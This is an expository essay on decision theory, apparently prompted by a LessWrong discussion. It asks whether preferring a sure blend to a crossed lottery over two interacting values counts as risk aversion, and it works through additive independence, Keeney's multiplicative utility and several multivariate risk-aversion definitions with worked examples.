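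To find an agent whose ranking is not linear in mixtures, we have to leave expected utility. The agent from Buchak's theory with linear utility and r(p) = p² finds a sure 25 exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. If we toss a coin to decide which of these two it gets, the result is a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 25 and a quarter chance of 100. The agent values that at

0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75,

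so it would rather have either option than a coin flip between them. There is only one quantity here, so this has nothing to do with interaction. Conversely, the product agent has plenty of interaction and is perfectly linear in the probabilities. For agents like Buchak's with linear utility, Wakker and Yang (2021), in *Concave/convex weighting and utility functions for risk*, prove that disliking mixtures of lotteries and liking blends of outcomes are equivalent, which they say nobody had known before.

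The terms are awkward even within this literature, because a preference ranking and the function that represents it get opposite labels. Wakker and Yang use "convexity of preference" when the function is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture never scores below the worse of its parts. Wang and Wu call the opposite condition, in which a mixture never scores above the better of its parts, quasi-convexity of the function, and note that other authors call it concavity of the preference.

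### When the blend is worse

In the table below, the second column describes how utility changes with one value while the other stays fixed. The word "tastes" has its meaning from economics.

| Utility | Curvature in each value | Tastes | Crossed lottery | Sure (5, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | Linear | Convex, with blends only as good as equally good extremes | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
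| xy | Linear | Convex | 9 | 25 | (5, 5) |
| min(x, y) | Concave | Convex | 1 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| max(x, y) | Convex | Non-convex | 9 | 5 | Lottery |

The pattern reverses when utility is the maximum, max(x, y). An agent with this utility cares only about whichever value is higher, so it prefers both (9, 1) and (1, 9) to (5, 5), and its tastes are non-convex. But max(x, y) is a convex function, so an expected-utility agent never finds a lottery worse than its average. It chooses the crossed lottery over the blend, though both would score 5 if it took the maximum of the average amounts. It also likes gambles over one value alone. With y at 5, an even chance of 1 or 9 units of x is worth 7, while the sure average is worth 5.

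So the claim that "agents with non-convex preferences turn down lotteries" is false of this agent if "non-convex" describes tastes. If "non-convex" describes the utility function, an expected-utility agent with non-convex utility turns down at least one lottery in favour of its blend. The phrase "not a weighted sum" is too broad to help, because it covers the maximum as well as the minimum.

Economists also have reasons to worry about non-convex tastes. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on two goods. If utility is the product of the two quantities, the shopper spends $5 on each good, and buys slightly less of one if its price rises slightly. If utility is the larger of the two quantities, the shopper spends everything on the cheaper good, and a one-cent price change can make them switch entirely. If this second shopper is the only customer and the shops have 5 units of each good, no prices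 will lead the shopper to buy exactly what is for sale. At $1 each, the shopper wants 10 units of one good and none of the other. With many such shoppers the problem can disappear, since half can buy one good and half the other. Textbooks often assume convex tastes, which avoids these jumps.

Both patterns are common outside shopping. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the "goods" in their theory can be considerations such as the attention a person gives to each of two projects, or the welfare of that person and their partner. If the projects are the words and music of a song, neither is much use without the other, so it makes sense to divide attention between them. If they are two entries for a competition that counts only the better one, it may make sense to neglect one. A long jumper's result is the best of several jumps, so the jumper would prefer one excellent jump and one terrible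 one to two average ones.

The period we consider can matter too. Someone with a free weekend might prefer two days at the beach or two days in the mountains to a day at each with a long drive between them. Over a whole summer, the same person might want some of both.

Risk aversion and interaction can cancel out, as they do for money in two bank accounts. Suppose x and y are the balances and utility is √(x + y), since only the total matters. With 5 in the second account for certain, the owner prefers 5 in the first to an even chance of 1 or 9, because the expected utilities are about 3.16 and 3.10. But the owner is indifferent between a sure (5, 5) and the crossed lottery, an even chance of (1, 9) or (9, 1), because the total is 10 either way.

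## Why can the second reason not be rewritten as the first?

The LessWrong commenter who saw risk aversion in the food-and-water case proposed removing it by rescaling each value separately. For example, if utility rises with the logarithm of the amount of food when everything else is fixed, we should count log-food instead of food, and it will then make sense to maximise the average.

The recipe works for an agent whose utility is log x + log y, because its utility is the sum of the rescaled values. The product agent is already risk neutral about each value alone, so the recipe leaves its quantities unchanged. It still turns down the crossed lottery, an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9), in favor of a sure (3.1, 3.1).

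That was the point of the reply that risk aversion had never been the issue. The first commenter conceded this, then partly retracted the concession by stating when averages would be enough. Utility must be linear in each value when the expected amounts of the others are fixed, and it must not depend on how the others are spread around their averages. An agent that meets both conditions finds every lottery exactly as good as its blend, so its utility is a weighted sum of the values, possibly plus a constant.

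The product agent doesn't meet this condition. Suppose we offer this agent either (4, 5) for sure or the crossed lottery. The average amount of y is 5 in both, and the lottery has more x on average, but the agent values the sure option at 20 and the lottery at 9. If y were certain to be 5, the agent would always prefer more x on average. One participant doubted that the things people intuitively regard as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's, meet the condition either.

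Perhaps a cleverer rescaling would do better than the logarithm. There are three arguments against this, and the first is weaker than it looks.

### Equally good prizes

Suppose x and y are the sides of a rectangular field, and a farmer wants as much land as possible. The crossed lottery gives a field that is 9 by 1 or 1 by 9. The farmer doesn't know which way the field will run but knows its area will be 9. A 5 by 5 field has an area of 25, so the farmer can prefer it without having any view about risk.

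Every expected-utility agent with the product agent's tastes makes the same choice. If its utility is φ(xy), where φ is some increasing function, the crossed lottery is worth φ(9), as much as a sure (3, 3), whatever the shape of φ. The shape makes a great deal of difference to the aligned lottery, an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1):

| Utility | Crossed lottery is as good as | Aligned lottery is as good as |
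|---|---|---|
| (xy)¹⁰ | (3, 3) | (8.69, 8.69) |
| xy | (3, 3) | (6.40, 6.40) |
| log(xy) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| −1/(xy) | (3, 3) | (1.41, 1.41) |

The agent in the first row loves risk so much that it would turn down a sure (8.6, 8.6) for the aligned lottery, which gives it (1, 1) half the time. But it would still trade the crossed lottery for a sure (3.1, 3.1).

Switching from expected utility to Buchak's theory doesn't help. When the prizes are equally good, r has no improvement to weight, so if utility is xy, the lottery is worth 9 whatever r is. The prizes don't have to be exactly equal in value for the problem to remain. If the second prize were (1, 10), every agent in the table would find the lottery at least as good as (3, 3) and no better than (3.17, 3.17), while the blend would be (5, 5.5), which is better than either.

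So the refusal doesn't come from a fear of ending up badly off overall, but it could still come from caution about x and caution about y, as the third row shows. Since log(xy) = log x + log y, the agent in that row has additive utility, and the commenter's recipe works perfectly on it. The agent would swap an even chance of 1 or 9 units of x for 3 units, whatever the amount of y, and likewise for y. It is risk-averse only over single quantities, and it still refuses the lottery.

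The logarithmic agent and the product agent have identical tastes, which are additive in the sense that a sum of logarithms represents them. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) connects this kind of additivity with preferences in which the trade-offs among some values don't depend on the amounts of the others. Those trade-offs are between sure outcomes, so an agent such as the product agent can have additive tastes without additive utility. We need the aligned lottery to tell the two agents apart.

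### The same odds, a different worth

In the survival case, the original coin flip gives either food or water. Another flip could give either 1000 units of both or nothing. Both flips offer an even chance of food and an even chance of water, but the original is worth one day, while the other is worth an average of 501 days, the same as a sure (500, 500).

Suppose we know everything about a person's attitudes to gambles over food and to gambles over water. This might include a certainty equivalent for each, or a function r for weighting each value's probabilities. If we calculate a lottery's worth from the odds of food and the odds of water taken separately, the two flips must come out equal however we combine those odds, because both flips give the same odds of each. No theory of this form can therefore describe someone who values the flips differently because they want to survive.

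For the product agent, we can calculate exactly what such a theory misses. Write x = E[x] + d and y = E[y] + e, where d and e are the amounts by which each value differs from its average. Then

xy = E[x]E[y] + E[x]e + E[y]d + de.

When we average over the lottery, the two middle terms vanish, because d and e both average zero. The average of de is the covariance of x and y, which is positive when the two values tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. So

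E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y).

In the crossed lottery, one value is always 4 above its average while the other is 4 below, so the covariance is −16 and the lottery is worth 25 − 16 = 9. In the aligned lottery, the covariance is +16 and the lottery is worth 25 + 16 = 41. If a separate coin decided each value, the outcomes (9, 9), (9, 1), (1, 9) and (1, 1) would be equally likely and the covariance would be zero. The lottery would then be worth 25, the same as a sure (5, 5), so the product agent would be indifferent between them. The agent prefers the sure average to a lottery only when the covariance is negative.

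A similar formula holds approximately for other smooth utility functions. If d and e are small, we can approximate u near the average outcome by its slopes and second derivatives there:

u(x, y) ≈ u + uₓd + u_y e + ½uₓₓd² + ½u_yy e² + uₓ_y de.

On the right, u and its derivatives are all measured at the average outcome. The derivative uₓ is the worth of a little more x, uₓₓ is how that worth changes as x increases, and uₓ_y is how it changes as y increases. Averaging removes the two slope terms and leaves

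E[u] ≈ u + ½uₓₓVar(x) + ½u_yy Var(y) + uₓ_y Cov(x, y).

The variance terms represent risk aversion over each value. Dividing −uₓₓ by uₓ gives the Arrow-Pratt coefficient for x with y held fixed, which Keeney uses to define conditional risk aversion. The last term represents interaction. If we change which amounts of x and y occur together but keep the odds of each amount the same, only the covariance changes.

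The two bank accounts from the previous section show how the terms can offset each other. With utility √(x + y), only the total matters, so u_xx, u_yy and u_xy are equal and negative. In the crossed lottery, both variances are 16 and the covariance is −16, so the terms are in the proportions 8, 8 and −16 and cancel. In the aligned lottery, the covariance is +16, so the terms add up. The formula gives about 2.91 for the aligned lottery, whose true value is 2.83; the blend's value is 3.16. The approximation isn't very accurate here because the amounts vary too widely.

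The formula also shows why rescaling fails. Replacing x with an increasing, smooth function of x, and doing the same for y, can change uₓₓ however we like, and can even make it zero. But it only multiplies uₓ_y by a positive number, the product of two conversion rates between old and new units, so complements remain complements on every scale. Changing the utility function itself from xy to log(xy) would remove the interaction, but it would also change the choices. An agent with the new function is indifferent between the crossed and aligned lotteries, whereas the product agent would give up a lot to have the aligned one.

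The survival formula has no second derivative where food equals water, because the value of additional food drops suddenly at that point. We can still compare the two coin flips, since that doesn't require second derivatives.

### When the pairing doesn't matter

It's natural to ask which agents we can describe one value at a time. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1965) answered this for two values by considering pairs of 50-50 gambles. Suppose that for any amounts x and x′ of one value, and y and y′ of the other, the agent is indifferent between

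- an even chance of (x, y) or (x′, y′), and
- an even chance of (x, y′) or (x′, y).

The gambles have the same odds for each value but pair the amounts differently, as the aligned and crossed lotteries do. Fishburn showed that indifference between such gambles makes utility a function of x plus a function of y.

The proof is short. For an expected-utility agent, indifference means that

u(x, y) + u(x′, y′) = u(x, y′) + u(x′, y).

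This holds for any amounts, so we can choose a reference outcome (x₀, y₀) and use it for x′ and y′. Rearranging gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)].

The first term on the right depends only on x and the bracket depends only on y, so utility is additive. Conversely, if u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), the expected utility of any lottery is E[f(x)] + E[g(y)]. This sum depends only on the odds of x and the odds of y, so re-pairing them has no effect. An agent that is indifferent to re-pairing in 50-50 gambles is therefore indifferent to it in all lotteries. Decision theorists call this property additive independence.

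The commenter's recipe can work exactly when utility is additive in x and y. If utility is f(x) + g(y), we can count f(x) and g(y) instead of x and y, and the agent will judge every lottery by their averages. Conversely, if the agent judges every lottery by the averages of separately rescaled values, its utility must be a weighted sum of those values plus a constant, which is also additive. By the theorem, utility is additive only if the agent never cares how the values are paired. So we can rewrite a refusal as risk aversion about each value, in a way that fits all of the agent's choices at once, only if the agent is indifferent to the pairing.

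In another paper from the same year, *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn gave a version for any number of values. He was concerned with procedures for rating people and products on several criteria, most of which rely on this kind of independence, often implicitly. Someone who scores job applicants by adding points for skill and points for honesty assumes, though many employers would disagree, that an even chance of an applicant with both qualities or one with neither is as good as an even chance of one with only skill or one with only honesty.

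The name "additive independence" is confusing, because the product agent violates it but satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Fishburn and Wakker treat independence for risky choices and independence among the attributes of an outcome as separate ideas with a connected history.

Additive independence is also a much stronger assumption than that more of each value is always better. In an example from *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013), an agent prefers lotteries in which health and wealth are positively correlated, so its choices depend on more than the separate probabilities of health and wealth. Someone can want to be healthy whether rich or poor and still think that money is more useful to the healthy.

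An agent can also be additive about some of its values and not others. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes utilities that are sums over groups of values, where the groups may overlap. The agent must then be indifferent between lotteries that give the same odds for each group of values. For example, suppose someone cares about food, water and the size of a bequest to their sister, and their utility is days survived plus some function of the bequest. They don't mind whether a large bequest comes with good supplies or bad ones, so we can rescale the bequest separately. We can't do the same for food, because they do mind whether it comes with water.

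### Interaction as a separate number

Keeney studied a weaker condition, utility independence. One value is utility independent of another if the agent ranks gambles over the first the same way no matter where we fix the second. For smooth utility functions that increase in a single numerical value, utility independence is equivalent to risk independence, but it also makes sense when the value isn't a single number or when more of it isn't always better.

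Not all preferences satisfy utility independence. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* gives the example of a diner whose preference between red and white wine depends on the main course. For that diner, wine isn't utility independent of food. The product agent satisfies utility independence, but the minimum agent violates both utility independence and risk independence.

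When each value is utility independent of the other, the utility function has a simple form. Set the utility of a reference outcome (x₀, y₀) to zero, and let a(x) = u(x, y₀) and b(y) = u(x₀, y). Since the ranking of gambles over x doesn't depend on y, changing y can only stretch and shift the utility of x, so

u(x, y) = b(y) + G(y)a(x)

for some positive stretching factor G(y). By the same reasoning about y,

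u(x, y) = a(x) + H(x)b(y).

Setting these equal and rearranging, we get

(G(y) − 1)/b(y) = (H(x) − 1)/a(x),

wherever we aren't dividing by zero. The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal a constant, k. Then G(y) = 1 + k·b(y), and

u(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + k·a(x)b(y).

The functions a and b contain the agent's attitude to risk in each value, and k contains the interaction. If k is zero, utility is additive. Otherwise we can rewrite the formula as

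1 + k·u(x, y) = (1 + k·a(x))(1 + k·b(y)),

which is why people call it the multiplicative form.

The sign of k determines which pairing the agent prefers. The aligned lottery's expected utility minus the crossed lottery's is

½k[a(9) − a(1)][b(9) − b(1)].

With (1, 1) as the reference outcome, the product agent has a(x) = x − 1, b(y) = y − 1 and k = 1. The difference is ½ × 8 × 8 = 32, as before. With (0, 0) as the reference outcome, the hospital that needs only one of its two backup generators has a(x) = 10x, b(y) = 10y and k = −0.01. The difference is −32 percentage points, so the hospital prefers the crossed lottery. *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* links a negative k to a kind of risk aversion that exists only when there are several values.

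The size of k means little by itself. Doubling every utility halves k, and using (2, 2) as the product agent's reference outcome lowers it from 1 to 0.25, but neither changes its sign.

Keeney's form also allows us to separate the two reasons in a single refusal. Let x̂ and ŷ be the certainty equivalents of the gambles over x and y, each taken with the other value fixed. For any lottery, an agent of this kind has

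E[u] = u(x̂, ŷ) + k·Cov(a(x), b(y)).

If the values are statistically independent, the covariance is zero, and the lottery is exactly as good as a sure (x̂, ŷ). Keeney derived this special case, and the general formula follows from the same calculation.

Suppose an agent with utility √(xy) is cautious about each value and prefers to have them together. A sure (5, 5) has a utility of 5. With y fixed, the agent finds an even chance of 1 or 9 units of x as good as a sure 4 units, since the average of √1 and √9 is 2. So if separate coins decided x and y, the lottery would be as good as (4, 4), which has a utility of 4. The crossed lottery, which gives either (1, 9) or (9, 1), has a utility of only 3. Of the two points lost relative to (5, 5), one comes from caution about each value and the other from the pairing.

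The second effect reverses for the aligned lottery, which brings the utility back to 5. This agent is indifferent between the aligned lottery and its blend, even though it is risk averse about each of x and y.

An interviewer who asks about only one value at a time will learn nothing about k. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains why such questions are appealing when utility is additive. We can find the utility of a middling amount of x by asking which gamble between the best and worst amounts is equally good, without specifying the amounts of the other values, and then we only have to put the values on a common scale. But an agent with utility x + y and an agent with utility xy would give the same answers about gambles over x alone or y alone, because both are risk neutral about each value. Keeney's procedure therefore requires the utilities of two further outcomes, to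 put the separate functions on the same scale and to find k.

One result might seem to favour additive utility. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, consider the additive form, the multiplicative form and a more general "quasi-additive" one. They show that if an agent's utility takes one of these forms and has no upper or lower limit, then either it is additive or some of the agent's preferences reverse. In the multiplicative form, an extra unit of a(x) is worth 1 + k·b(y), so if k is positive and b(y) has no lower limit, more x makes things worse when b(y) is low enough. With utility xy, this happens whenever y is negative.

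This doesn't matter for food, water or the sides of a field, which can't be negative. It matters more if the values are two people's welfare and a life can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad. Someone who thinks each person's happiness is worth more when the other is happy then needs either a limit on how bad a life can get or a utility function without mutual utility independence. One such function is the minimum of the two values, under which more of either is never worse, however negative the other is.

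### Redefining the values

A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a way to keep adding values together even when they interact. Let x be my happiness and y everyone else's, and suppose each is worthless without the other. Then we should count

v₁ = min(x, 10y) and v₂ = min(y, 10x)

instead. Option A gives (10, 0), option B gives (0, 10) and option C gives (2, 2). In the new values A and B both score (0, 0), and C scores (2, 2). If utility is v₁ + v₂, C is worth 4 and the others nothing.

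The commenter who gave the food-and-water example accepted the new values and added a coin flip between A and B. On average, the flip gives more happiness than C (5 of each kind rather than 2) but less of v₁ and v₂. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of the new values will therefore choose C over the flip, and every such refusal will look like a preference for more of those values over less.

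Using v₁ and v₂ makes averages meaningful again, but it doesn't turn the second reason into the first. The agent isn't risk averse about v₁ or v₂, since its utility is linear in both. The interaction also remains, because v₁ is defined in terms of everyone else's happiness as well as mine. In terms of x and y, an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0) is still worth 10, and an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) is still worth nothing, although the odds of each kind of happiness are the same in both lotteries.

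This particular formula also makes no difference unless one kind of happiness is more than ten times the other, because otherwise v₁ is just x and v₂ is just y. So (9, 1), (1, 9) and (5, 5) all have a utility of 10, and the agent is indifferent between the crossed lottery and the blend. If we replaced the tens with twos, (9, 1) would have a utility of 3 and the agent would again refuse the lottery. We have to know how the values interact before we can choose the right definitions.

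*Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013) offers a more general way to redescribe values, assigning utility to underlying "utility factors" much as a probability distribution assigns probability to events. To illustrate, suppose health alone is worth 1, wealth alone is worth 1, and having both is worth 5. We can treat these values as sums of three factors, with 1 for health, 1 for wealth and 3 for the combination. An even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5, and an even chance of one or the other is worth 1. The same-odds argument no longer applies, because the first lottery gives a half chance of the third factor and the second gives none.

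However, the third factor can't vary independently of the other two. Once we know whether someone is healthy and whether they are wealthy, we know whether they have the combination. The values in the happiness example are tied together in a similar way, since neither v₁ nor v₂ can be more than ten times the other. No outcome has plenty of one and none of the other, so we can't offer the agent the gambles that would test whether it cares how the two are paired.

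Redefinition is most convincing when the new value is what the agent cared about all along. A hiker, for example, probably wants food and water only to stay alive. Redefinition is less convincing for happiness. Someone may care about their own happiness and other people's, each for its own sake, and also think that each is worth more alongside the other. "My happiness, up to ten times everyone else's" is an odd thing to value, and the main reason to introduce it is to get the right total.

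### Counting only utility

Another participant proposed removing food and water from the list of values and keeping only the number of days survived. We could do the same for the farmer by counting area and ignoring the sides of the field. The crossed lottery then gives 9 units of land for certain and the blend gives 25, so preferring the blend needs no further explanation.

When the single quantity has a natural unit, such as days or acres, we can still ask whether the agent is risk averse about it, but the answer won't explain why they refuse the lottery. A person who takes the coin flip between food and water is certain to survive for one day, and a person who takes (100, 100) is certain to survive for 100.2 days. Neither option carries any risk about survival time, so someone who loved gambling with their life would make the same choice as someone who hated it.

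We can also describe any expected-utility agent, whatever its values, by counting only utility. The agent then always prefers a higher average of this one quantity. That description is enough to predict its choices if we already know the utility of every outcome. But it leaves out what the agent has, so we can't use it to work out whether a hiker with 100 units of food and 5 of water should look for food or water next.

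If we define risk aversion as aversion to risk in utility, we also fail to turn the second reason into the first, because neither then counts as risk aversion. An expected-utility agent is risk neutral in utility by construction, so even the cautious agent with square-root utility for food isn't risk averse under this definition.

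## Is it still risk aversion in some wider sense?

Rescaling food and water separately can't explain the refusal, but that rules out risk aversion only if risk aversion has to concern one quantity at a time. Economists have been extending the idea to bundles of goods since about 1970. On the simplest extension, a risk-averse agent would prefer a sure (5, 5) to the crossed lottery, an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9).

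### Joint concavity

With one quantity, an expected-utility agent is risk averse if its utility function is concave. With two, we can require the function to be jointly concave, meaning concave in every direction, including when both quantities change together. Jensen's inequality still holds, so an agent with such a function, for example √(xy), never prefers a lottery to its blend.

A function can be concave in each value separately without being jointly concave. The product xy is linear in each value, but it equals s² when x and y both equal s, so it curves upwards along the diagonal from (1, 1) to (9, 9). So the product agent isn't risk averse by this definition. It isn't risk-seeking either, because on the line from (9, 1) to (1, 9) the product rises from 9 to 25 and then falls back to 9.

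We can still compare how risk averse two agents are, as Kihlstrom and Mirman (1974) did in *Risk aversion with many commodities*. Karni (1988) summarises their main result in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis of Multivariate Risk Aversion*. If two expected-utility agents have the same tastes, the first agent's utility is a concave function of the second's exactly when the first would trade a lottery for any sure bundle that the second would trade it for. This is the Arrow-Pratt comparison with bundles in place of amounts of money.

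The condition about tastes matters. According to Karni (1981), in *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion*, Arrow and Pratt had no need to mention it, because with a single good all the utility functions they considered represent the same preference for more over less. With two goods, suppose we compare the product agent with an agent whose utility is x + y. The product agent refuses the crossed lottery in favour of (5, 5), while the other agent is indifferent, so the product agent looks more risk averse. But the two agents disagree even when nothing is uncertain, since the other agent is indifferent between (5, 5) and a sure (9, 1), and the product agent isn't. The product agent also looks less risk averse when the lottery is the aligned one, an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1), because it prefers that lottery to (5, 5) while the other agent is again indifferent.

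### A neutral agent for given tastes

If we can compare only agents with the same tastes, it would help to know which of them is risk neutral. *Least concave utility functions* (Debreu 1983, first published in 1976) offers a candidate, the agent with the least concave utility function. If any jointly concave function represents the agents' tastes, there is a least concave one, and every other concave function representing those tastes is a concave transformation of it. For tastes represented by the product xy, *Risk Neutrality Regions* (Kannai, Selden and colleagues 2015) gives √(xy) as the least concave function.

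Any utility function that represents these tastes has the form h(√(xy)), where h is increasing. On the diagonal, where x and y both equal s, its value is h(s). If the utility function is jointly concave, it must be concave along the diagonal, so h must be concave. Since √(xy) is itself jointly concave, it is the least concave of the jointly concave utility functions that represent these tastes.

This lets us split a concave utility function into √(xy), which describes the agent's tastes, and h, which describes its attitude to risk. If h is a straight line, the agent seems to be risk neutral. It is indifferent between the aligned lottery and (5, 5), as we'd hope.

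Kihlstrom later described the least concave function as the risk-neutral way to represent an agent's preferences, but Kannai and colleagues object that an agent with this function is neutral only towards a special set of lotteries. For √(xy), these are the lotteries whose outcomes all lie on one straight line from the origin, so that the ratio of x to y never varies. The agent isn't neutral towards the crossed lottery, or even towards gambles over x alone. Complete neutrality would require utility to be a weighted sum of the values, which is impossible with product tastes, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

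The benchmark also depends on which values are uncertain. Suppose someone earns 10 this year and expects to earn 6 next year, can save at no interest, and ranks spending plans by the product of the two years' spending. If next year's income is certain, they should save 2 and spend 8 in each year. If it is instead 0 or 12 with equal chances, a person who maximises the expected product still saves 2, because their choice depends only on average income, but a person who maximises the expected square root of the product saves 3.125. Kannai and colleagues show that when one good is certain, the neutral function for these tastes is xy, and that earlier work on saving had wrongly used the square root. So a person who maximises the expected product is risk neutral if only one value is uncertain, but less risk averse than the neutral agent if both are.

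### Hedging between values

Scott Richard's *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975) had proposed a test that doesn't involve averages. It compares two gambles over a better and a worse amount of each value. The first gives an even chance of the better x with the worse y or the worse x with the better y. The second gives an even chance of both better amounts or both worse ones. As Aumann states the definition, a risk-averse agent always prefers the first gamble. In our example, this means preferring the crossed lottery to the aligned one. Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny gave this preference a more descriptive name, "correlation aversion", in 1980.

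An agent with additive utility is risk neutral by this test, because it is indifferent to how the amounts are paired. The product agent prefers the aligned lottery, so it is risk-seeking, even though it refuses the crossed lottery in favour of (5, 5). The hospital that needs only one of its two backup generators is risk averse by the same test, although it prefers the crossed lottery to a sure (5, 5).

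Marco Scarsini, whose own paper built on Richard's definition, wrote in 1988 that it "has nothing to do with what is generally known as risk aversion". Aumann disagrees, arguing that Richard's definition and the Arrow-Pratt definition are the same, provided that we measure the goods on the right scale.

### A scale built from tastes

We can find Aumann's scale without asking about a single gamble. An agent with product tastes finds (3, 1) as good as (1, 3), so raising x from 1 to 3 makes up for lowering y from 3 to 1. It also finds (9, 1) as good as (3, 3), so raising x from 3 to 9 makes up for the same loss of y. If both changes offset the same loss, we should count them as steps of equal size, which puts 3 halfway between 1 and 9. Continuing in this way gives a logarithmic scale for each value, and the worth of a bundle is

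v = ln x + ln y.

We then ask how utility curves as v increases. The product is eᵛ, which curves upwards, as does its square root, though less sharply. The logarithm of the product is v itself, so its graph is a straight line. The function −1/(xy) is −e⁻ᵛ, which is concave. Aumann proves that when such a scale exists, utility is concave in v exactly when the agent is risk averse by Richard's test.

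For these four functions, the Arrow-Pratt coefficients measured against v are −1, −½, 0 and 1. Each is the same at every v, which Aumann shows happens exactly when the agent's ranking of gambles over one value doesn't depend on the amounts of the others.

Aumann argues that this scale matters because of what happens when an agent faces many gambles in a row. Suppose an agent ranks bundles by the product of the amounts of many different goods. In each round it chooses between a sure amount of a new good and an even chance of 1 or 9 units of it. If it maximises the expected product, it will gamble rather than accept 4.9 units. After 20 rounds, it will have a better bundle than 4.9 units of each good only if at least 15 of the gambles yield 9 units, which has a probability of about 2 per cent.

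An agent that maximises the expectation of −1 divided by the product has the opposite problem. It values each gamble at 1.8 units, so it will accept 1.9 units instead of gambling. After 20 rounds, there is a 98 per cent chance that gambling would have given it a bundle it prefers. Aumann calls a policy risk-averse if following it for long enough is certain to leave the agent worse off than the gambles it turned down would have. The logarithmic agent, which values each gamble at 3 units, is on the boundary.

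The product agent could reply that it cares about the average product, and that a few very lucky runs make gambling worthwhile. That reply is consistent with expected utility. But the agent is still accepting a very high chance of a worse bundle for a small chance of a much better one, so "risk-seeking" seems a reasonable description.

Aumann calls two outcomes perfectly hedged when the gain in one value exactly makes up for the loss in the other. The crossed lottery is a gamble between two such outcomes, (9, 1) and (1, 9), so it involves no risk by the agent's own ranking. An agent that gives up this lottery for (5, 5) can't be doing so to avoid risk in Aumann's sense.

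### Four agents with the same tastes

The table below applies these definitions to four expected-utility agents. All four rank sure bundles by the product xy, so they differ only in their attitude to risk.

| Utility | Crossed lottery is as good as | Aligned lottery is as good as | Joint concavity | Compared with Debreu's benchmark | Richard's test and Aumann's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | (3, 3) | (6.4, 6.4) | Neither averse nor seeking | Less risk averse | Risk-seeking |
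| √(xy) | (3, 3) | (5, 5) | Risk averse | Neutral | Risk-seeking |
| ln(xy) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | Risk averse | More risk averse | Neutral |
| −1/(xy) | (3, 3) | (1.4, 1.4) | Risk averse | More risk averse | Risk averse |

Only the last agent has the same classification under every definition. The second is risk averse, risk neutral or risk seeking, depending on the definition. But all four agents prefer (5, 5) to the crossed lottery, and they all value the lottery equally.

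In one sense, we can call the refusal risk aversion. Kannai and colleagues describe an agent as risk averse towards a particular lottery if it prefers getting the lottery's average for sure to taking the lottery. Every agent in the table, including the product agent, is risk averse towards the crossed lottery in that sense. But this description only restates the agent's choice, so it can't be the reason for it.

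Joint concavity is a better candidate for a reason, because it is a general feature of an agent that could show up in many choices. It implies that the last three agents won't prefer the crossed lottery to (5, 5), but the first agent makes the same choice without it. And making an agent more cautious doesn't change what it would exchange for the crossed lottery, because the lottery's outcomes are equally good. *On Risk Aversion, Classical Demand Theory, and KM Preferences*, which builds on Kihlstrom and Mirman, similarly traces the effect of risk aversion on consumers' choices to the riskiness of utility rather than of the good.

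If the outcomes aren't equally good, attitude to risk has some effect, but tastes can still matter more. The four agents find an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 25) as good as getting a bundle between about (3.6, 3.6) and (4.1, 4.1) for certain, depending on the agent. All of them find the blend, (5, 13), as good as (8.1, 8.1), so most of the refusal comes from tastes.

The table also shows that how x and y interact depends on an agent's attitude to risk as well as its tastes. For the first two agents, more x makes an extra unit of y more useful, so x and y are complements in this sense. For the third it makes no difference, and for the fourth it makes the extra unit less useful. Kannai (1979), in *The ALEP Definition of Complementarity and Least Concave Utility Functions*, suggests using the least concave function to decide whether goods are complements. Here that function is √(xy), so x and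 y are complements for all four agents. This gives a single answer for each set of tastes, but it counts x and y as complements even for the logarithmic agent, which doesn't care how their amounts are paired.

### Setting tastes and risk separately

Expected utility leaves less freedom than the table might suggest. Once we know an agent's tastes, we can infer from its gambles over one value how it will gamble over both. For example, if an agent has product tastes and is neutral about all gambles over x when y is 1, its utility must be xy, up to the choice of zero and unit. Aumann concludes that attitudes to risk within one good and between goods are "one and the same". This doesn't rescue a theory based only on gambles over single values, because the inference also requires knowing the agent's tastes.

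Selden (1978), in *A New Representation of Preferences over "Certain x Uncertain" Consumption Pairs*, lets us choose a person's attitude to risk independently of their tastes over sure amounts. Selden considers a person who knows how much they will consume this year but not next year. We first use the person's attitude to risk to replace next year's gamble with its certainty equivalent, then use their tastes to rank the resulting pairs of sure amounts.

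Suppose next year's consumption, y, is 1 or 9 with equal chances, and a person judges such gambles by the expected value of −e⁻ʸ. The gamble's certainty equivalent is about 1.69. If the person ranks pairs of this year's and next year's consumption by their product, and this year's consumption is 2, the pair's value is 2 × 1.69 = 3.38. The certainty equivalent would still be 1.69 if this year's consumption were 1 or 10.

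No expected-utility agent can have these tastes together with this attitude to risk. If this year's consumption is x, the closest such an agent can come is the utility function −e⁻ˣʸ, which gives the same certainty equivalent when x is 1, but only about 1.35 when x is 2. Kihlstrom and Mirman had already distinguished tastes from attitude to risk, but within expected utility. Selden shows that expected utility is the special case of the two-step method in which a further axiom ties attitude to risk to tastes.

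This strengthens the case for distinguishing tastes from risk aversion. It doesn't settle how to treat the crossed lottery, though, because the method requires the first amount to be certain, and neither amount in that lottery is.

### When tastes don't fit the definitions

Some of these definitions work for product tastes but not for others. Aumann's scale requires a given step in x to count the same whatever y is. If an agent cares only about min(x, y), raising x from 5 to 9 is worth nothing when y is 1 and a good deal when y is 9, so no such scale exists. The survival formula doesn't have one either.

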